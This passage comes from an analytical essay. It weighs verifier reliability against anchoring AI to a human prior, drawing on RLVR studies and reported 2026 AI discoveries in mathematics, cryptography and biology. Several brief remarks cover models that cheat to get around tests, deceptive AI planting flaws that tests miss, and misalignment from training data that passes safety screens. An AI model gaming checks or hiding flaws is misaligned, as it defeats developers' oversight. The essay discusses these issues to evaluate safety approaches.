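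The strong model would lose this advantage on a task where both models nearly always fail. If the error rates stayed the same, its attempts would produce about 20 times as many false acceptances as the weak model's. The rates may differ, because the strong model's few failures on HumanEval may be concentrated on problems with unusually poor tests. Still, the difference is large enough that developers should measure e again when they switch to a stronger model.

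Reward models have a similar weakness, which developers can partly correct by adjusting the pass mark. When Iyengar applied a fixed pass mark to 19 reward models, 16 accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. After he reset the pass mark so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 did. Developers can't make the same correction to a test suite that only passes or fails a program, because it has no adjustable pass mark.

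### How deep in the prior training finds solutions

In RLVR, a model can learn only from solutions it finds. If it makes 16 attempts at a question in each round of training, a solution with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt will appear on average once every 62,500 rounds. Sampling therefore limits what the model can learn, even without the KL penalty.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared trained models with the models they were trained from on questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and general knowledge. They drew thousands of samples for many of the questions and recorded which questions each model could solve, counting a question as solved if at least one sample passed.

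| Trained model | Solved by both | Only after training | Only before training | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |

Training mostly made the models more reliable on questions they could already solve. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, for example, an early version of ProRL succeeded on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for its starting model. Both solved every puzzle when allowed 2,048 attempts. If the starting model's success rate were 12% on every puzzle, raising it to 96% would require a KL divergence of at least about 1.9 nats.

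These results suggest that an anchor can be fairly loose by everyday standards, yet much tighter than one-in-a-million solutions require. A solution that the starting model finds once in 8,192 attempts, the largest number used for the mathematics questions, can become certain under a ratio cap of 8,192 or a KL budget of 9.0 nats. A one-in-a-million solution would need a cap of a million or a budget of 13.8 nats. Of the questions that ProRL v2 solved, its starting model failed every attempt on only about 2%.

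The study can't show how rare the solutions to those new questions were. A run of 8,192 failures shows only, with 95% confidence, that a model's success rate is below about one in 2,700, so the true rate could be one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

Wu and colleagues suggest one way training might reach much rarer solutions. A model may get each step of a task right some of the time but rarely get all the steps right together. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each right a quarter of the time, so its chance of a complete solution is about one in a million. If practice on easier tasks raises its success rate on each step to 90%, that chance becomes 35%. The probability of each step has risen less than fourfold, but an anchor on complete solutions would have to allow their probability to rise more than 300,000-fold.

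In one comparison, training on worked solutions also led to more problems solved than RLVR when the model had many attempts. Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model in both ways on the same set of problems. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, RLVR scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but training on worked solutions scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). Worked solutions can show a model things it would rarely find by itself. Training on them also damaged safety much more than RLVR did in experiments by Cho and colleagues, although those involved different models and data.

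### When a right answer comes from wrong reasoning

Many of the starting models' rare successes may be guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. The paper responds to a study by Yue and colleagues, which argued that RLVR only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had.

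Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR. When they checked only the final answers, the starting model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the starting model's training data ended.

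They also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, then rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more common on average. But flawed reasoning is also rewarded when it happens to reach the right answer. Late in training, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

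If Wen and colleagues are right, the starting model's real solutions are rarer than you would infer from counting correct answers, and an anchor has to be looser to allow them. It is hard to tell how much looser, because the new measure also has false positives. It relies on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, with repeated checks and some review by the researchers. The trained model also showed little advantage on two easier benchmarks and no improvement on Minerva.

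Guessing also can't explain all of Wu and colleagues' results. On one set of programming problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass, the first version of ProRL failed to solve 21 problems that its starting model could solve, and solved only 10 that the starting model could not. The most likely interpretation is that RLVR improves the quality of reasoning on many problems but makes few entirely new ones solvable. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that occasional false acceptances can affect their counts when a model makes thousands of attempts.

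### Measured error rates and one-in-a-million solutions

The false positive rates in these experiments are far too high for a search for very rare solutions. By the earlier Bayes calculation, if u is one in a million, e must also be about one in a million for even half of the accepted outputs to be correct.

| Verifier and source of the outputs | Wrong outputs accepted (e) | Correct share of accepted outputs if u is one in a million |
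|---|---|---|
| HumanEval tests, Vicuna-7B | 1.5% | One in 15,000 |
| HumanEval tests, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | One in 250,000 |
| HumanEval tests, GPT-4o | 31% | One in 310,000 |
| Language-model judges, MATH-500 | 51% | About one in 540,000 |

Even the lowest rate in the table is 15,000 times too high for half of the accepted outputs to be correct. For most of the outputs accepted by the verifier with that rate to be correct, the model would have to succeed in more than about 1.5% of its attempts.

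These rates are averages, and some tests are much better than others. When Iyengar ran 80,403 programs through the public tests for programming contest problems, the tests for most problems accepted no wrong programs, while a few accepted many. But a test that rejects every one of a few thousand wrong programs could still have an error rate well above one in a million.

If a wrong output has a one-in-four chance of passing each of ten checks, and the checks' errors are independent, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all ten. But errors often coincide, as those of Iyengar's judges did.

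Deliberate cheating could make matters worse, because the rates in the table come from models that were simply trying to solve the problems. Some recent models look for ways around a test, according to figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues. Those figures don't measure how often the cheating succeeds, so they can't be compared directly with e.

The table also covers only useless outputs. None of these experiments measured f, the corresponding rate for dangerous outputs. Often f can be much higher than e without making the results unsafe, but a program's tests don't check for danger unless someone has written them to.

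Proof checkers are the exception to the high error rates. A correctly built checker never accepts an invalid proof, however many attempts a model makes, so a developer who has stated the theorem correctly can keep sampling for rare proofs for as long as computing power allows.

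## What the record of real systems shows

During 2026, AI systems solved several problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These results test the verifier reply on outputs nobody had produced before, unlike the laboratory benchmarks, whose answers were already known. The results also differ widely in how much a check could establish.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. With n switches, there are 2ⁿ possible settings. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. If they are right, a better method might reduce the number of steps, but that number would still grow exponentially with n.

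Most researchers built on the hypothesis instead of trying to disprove it. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). In August 2026, the entry *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* in an online list of open problems gave the record for 3-SAT as about 1.307ⁿ steps. A solution needed only a base below 1.3069.

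In late October OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day. In both papers the number of steps grows roughly as

2^(n log log n / √log n),

ignoring a constant in the exponent. For large enough n, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which is what ETH ruled out. But it shrinks very slowly as a share of n. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the exponent is 0.66n when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13n when n is 2^10,000.

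Both companies checked their proofs in Lean, which left open whether the theorem in each file matched the one in the paper. OpenAI's file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper does, which is still fast enough to refute ETH. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note published the next day, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider examined the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound.

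Anthropic used AI models to compare its formal proof with the printed one. If those models misread a definition the same way as the model that wrote the proof, the comparison would miss the error, much as Iyengar's judges often accepted the same wrong answers. But the risk is only that the two statements don't match, since Lean checked the argument. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that people could read it, and Novaknown reports that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' statements by hand.

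Another gap was that the Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave running times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, who independently replicated the work, reported in November that further checks had closed this gap for both companies. Toledo said that whether Lean's definition of ETH matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem". People therefore still have to judge whether the definitions match, but reading a definition is far easier than following the whole proof.

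The result could also do little harm. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. ETH was a favourable case for the verifier reply because an almost perfect check was available and a correct answer could hardly hurt anyone.

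### Larger searches and earlier failures

OpenAI used a much larger search for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It was trying to determine whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) dates the start of the effort to September 1. A week later OpenAI announced a proof that such a singularity can occur. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. Quanta Magazine reports that Lean checked this proof too.

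Search on this scale would be pointless without a reliable check, because nobody could read what 10,000 agents write in 88 hours. If each agent produced one supposed proof an hour, a verifier that wrongly passed one in a thousand would leave about 880 false proofs for people to sort through. Lean lets developers add more agents without creating this extra work.

The Riemann hypothesis is a rare case in which failed AI attempts are on record. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function that govern the distribution of the prime numbers all lie on a single line. *200 AI attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis. Zero proofs. Surprisingly interesting* (2026) describes a personal project in which an AI agent ran more than 200 research cycles over six months without finding a proof. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had also failed, but had raised the proven minimum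 share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI released a result on a weaker version of the hypothesis in early October, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). A proof of the full hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

If an agent fails 200 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1.5% per attempt. Those failures are even weaker evidence about a stronger model, so any estimate of u based on failed attempts can go out of date within months.

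The proof is also relevant to the dispute over plans for curing cancer and beating chess grandmasters. Richard Ngo guessed that an AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis safely, and no catastrophe accompanied the proof. This supports the view that danger depends on what an output can affect as well as on how hard the task is, but it doesn't show whether a system with wider freedom of action would be as safe.

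### How far the proofs lie from human work

Some of the mathematicians who examined these outputs disagreed with the assumption behind the objection to anchoring, which is that a model of human behaviour would very rarely produce outputs like them.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a belief about a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, quotes OpenAI's statement that mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids. The disproof used existing tools, but their application to this problem appears to be new. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model "just executed like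 an amazing mathematician".

The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested to the same magazine that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If she is right, the answer was rare partly because few people were looking for it. Suppose one expert in a thousand would try to disprove the conjecture, and one such attempt in a thousand would succeed. Then u is one in a million for a prompt that just states the problem, but one in a thousand for a prompt that asks for a counterexample. Adding that one-sentence request would make the useful output a thousand times more likely, and there is no obvious reason it would do the same for dangerous outputs.

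AI may often solve open problems using methods people already know. Scientific American describes an AI proof that combined methods people had already tried and got slightly further with them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told the magazine that people avoid problems with a reputation for difficulty, and that he expects AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports nine solutions to open Erdős problems from a system in which language models propose strategies and Lean checks each step.

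The simpler proofs that followed the ETH result also suggest that humans could have found it. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification a month later. This is weak evidence, though, because simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one, particularly when most of the field believes the result is false.

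Judging by the amount of search, the algorithm was probably not a one-in-a-million output *for the model that found it*. If a serious attempt at refuting ETH took at least 10,000 tokens, Claude's 14 million tokens would cover at most 1,400 attempts. That many attempts would find a solution with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt only about 0.14% of the time, but would find one with a one-in-a-thousand chance 75% of the time. The fact that two models found such algorithms on the same day supports the same conclusion. The calculation would mislead if Anthropic had run many searches of this size and reported only the successful one. It also assumes that attempts are independent, though later ones may have built on earlier ones.

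### A program that nobody could read in full

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude ported it from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervised the port, which covered about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Claude averaged about 34 lines a minute around the clock, so the supervisor had to rely mainly on tests.

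A port is unusually easy to test, because developers can give the old and new programs the same input and compare the results. Rust's compiler also catches many memory errors before the program runs. But a comparison can't detect a mistake that Claude copied from the original.

The port was superhuman only in its speed. People often translate programs from one language to another, and a competent team could have done this one given enough time. An anchor that kept each piece of code close to what a good programmer might write would not necessarily have prevented it. Much of the economic value of AI may come from work like this, for which u is not small.

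The Bun port supports the verifier reply's claim about usefulness. It provides little evidence of safety against an AI that tries to deceive its developers, because tests can miss a deliberately planted flaw.

### Correct results that can do harm

In other cases the danger comes from the output being correct. Digital signatures let people confirm who sent a message, and HAWK was a candidate US standard for signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. The Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours using about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack was published, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September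 2026). Their speed suggests that the attack was far easier to check than to find.

The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For a scheme designed to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, halving would leave 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery prevented harm. If banks and governments had already adopted it, the same text would have put them at risk. A verifier reading only the attack could not tell which case applied, because that depends on who uses HAWK.

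The symbols u and d represent useful and dangerous outputs as separate groups, but an attack like this belongs to both. An anchor that makes the attack more likely to appear as a warning also makes it more likely to appear as a weapon. Developers can still control who sees the result and when. In November OpenAI announced an automated system that had found and confirmed 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and written repairs for them. Each flaw could let a user with limited access take over the machine. A list of confirmed flaws helps defenders fix them, but it also helps any attacker who gets it before the repairs are installed.

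Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers, show the difference between the two kinds of judgement more clearly. An internal Claude model produced the results, published on November 30 in four papers, and Lean checked the proofs. One paper contains a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

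Lean could not show whether the attack threatened anyone. Its false positive rate f on that question is 100%, because it accepts harmless theorems as readily as dangerous ones. People had to compare the theorem with the systems in use, and a panel of cryptographers did so in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), published by the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The panel concluded that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant methods. The US standards agency, NIST, said on December 3 that it was still confident in its standards.

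The panel also expected the attack to improve. A later discovery could overturn the judgement that a proof's consequences are harmless, even though the proof itself stays valid. In these cases people had time to make that judgement because the outputs were papers, which have no effect until someone acts on them. They would not have that time with an agent that could use an attack as soon as it found one.

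### Discoveries that still need an experiment

In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (early October 2026) that nobody yet knew what the system did.

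Researchers can check that the genes are in the databases and resemble known ones. But someone has to make the enzymes and run experiments to find out what they do and whether they would be useful for editing genes. The agents completed about 20,000 agent-hours of searching in less than a day, but adding agents can't shorten a laboratory experiment in the same way. When the discovery was announced, experiments had not yet shown whether the enzymes were useful.

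It is also unclear how far the finding went beyond human work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his former team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) in The New York Times, Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. If a human team had already found much the same thing, the output was not especially rare among specialists, whichever account is right.

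A similar dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes proof. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on related problems and published formal proofs of their own. OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of how its work began. The dispute makes OpenAI's proof weaker evidence that AI can find what people would almost never find, though it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

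OpenAI has reported an even faster search in biology, carried out with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research. Thousands of agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. Newsroom America describes the result as possible biological mechanisms for scientists to test, so the laboratory work still has to be done. If only one proposed mechanism in fifty were right, scientists would expect to run about fifty experiments for each success, however quickly the agents had produced the list.

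Checks that examine an output but not its effects can also look stronger than they are. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and others, October 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Whether the gap is growing

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the study, described earlier, of programs that pass their tests but are still wrong. All three expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast it has effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations.

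The ETH result fits this view well, because OpenAI's model could refute the hypothesis but not explain the refutation clearly. The first version was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts raw research data and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The experts on ETH proposed a virtual meeting before the end of 2026, and a conference may follow in 2027. People therefore needed months to absorb a result that Claude had found with 14 million tokens.

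However, being easy to check is not always enough, because a check may confirm an answer without giving any hint of where to look for it. AI has done less well on the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of equation, and its rank measures how rich a supply of rational solutions it has. Anyone who claims that a curve has a rank of at least 32 can list 32 independent solutions for others to verify. Yet between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record only from 29 to 32, with a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, presented the race as a sign of AI's current limits.

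AI has also done some open-ended work well. When Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the useful result was on a related problem. Noticing that a failed approach can solve a different problem takes research judgement, even though others could then check the answer. Many tasks mix judgement and checkable answers in this way, so the line between open-ended and checkable work is less sharp than the word "chasm" implies.

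The gap may exist because open-ended work is hard to judge, which also makes the gap's size hard to measure. Experts disagree about whether an explanation is clear or a hypothesis is promising, but nobody disputes whether Lean accepted a proof. An AI could therefore improve a great deal at open-ended work before anyone could demonstrate it. The cases from 2026 support the claim by Kapoor and his colleagues that a gap exists in scientific work. They give much less support to the claim that it is growing, because showing growth would require comparable measurements from several years.

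### Missing failures and an unknown prior

Companies announce discoveries more often than failures. A developer that solved ten problems out of 1,000 could publish the same list of successes as one that tried only those ten. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives a rare complete count from an earlier project. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. The improvements were small, and Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have achieved any one of them in a few months.

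Nobody has published how improbable any of the 2026 discoveries was under a model of human behaviour, which is the more serious gap for the dispute over anchors. Researchers may be able to make a rough lower estimate of u by dividing a proof into its key steps, giving a base model all the steps up to a certain point, and counting how often it supplies the next one. If a proof had 20 such steps and the base model found each a quarter of the time, the chance of finding them all would be about one in a trillion. The true u would be higher, because other routes may lead to the same theorem. Even with a rough figure, researchers could tell whether a given anchor could have allowed the result.

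The systems that made these discoveries were also far from the human prior before their searches began, because developers had already trained them with reinforcement learning, often on problems with automatic checks. A proof might have a one-in-a-thousand chance under such a model and a one-in-a-trillion chance under its base model, and the number of attempts in a search can be used to estimate only the first probability. Developers also cannot assume that this training preserved whatever safety the prior offered. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote of advanced AI that "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default". Fortune (2026) reports his warning that one of the main tools for checking whether models follow users' intentions is becoming less effective.

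To measure how much a tight anchor would have reduced performance, a developer could repeat one of these searches with an anchored model and the same amount of computing. Mathematics would be a good first test because Lean could score both versions and a failed search would harm nobody.
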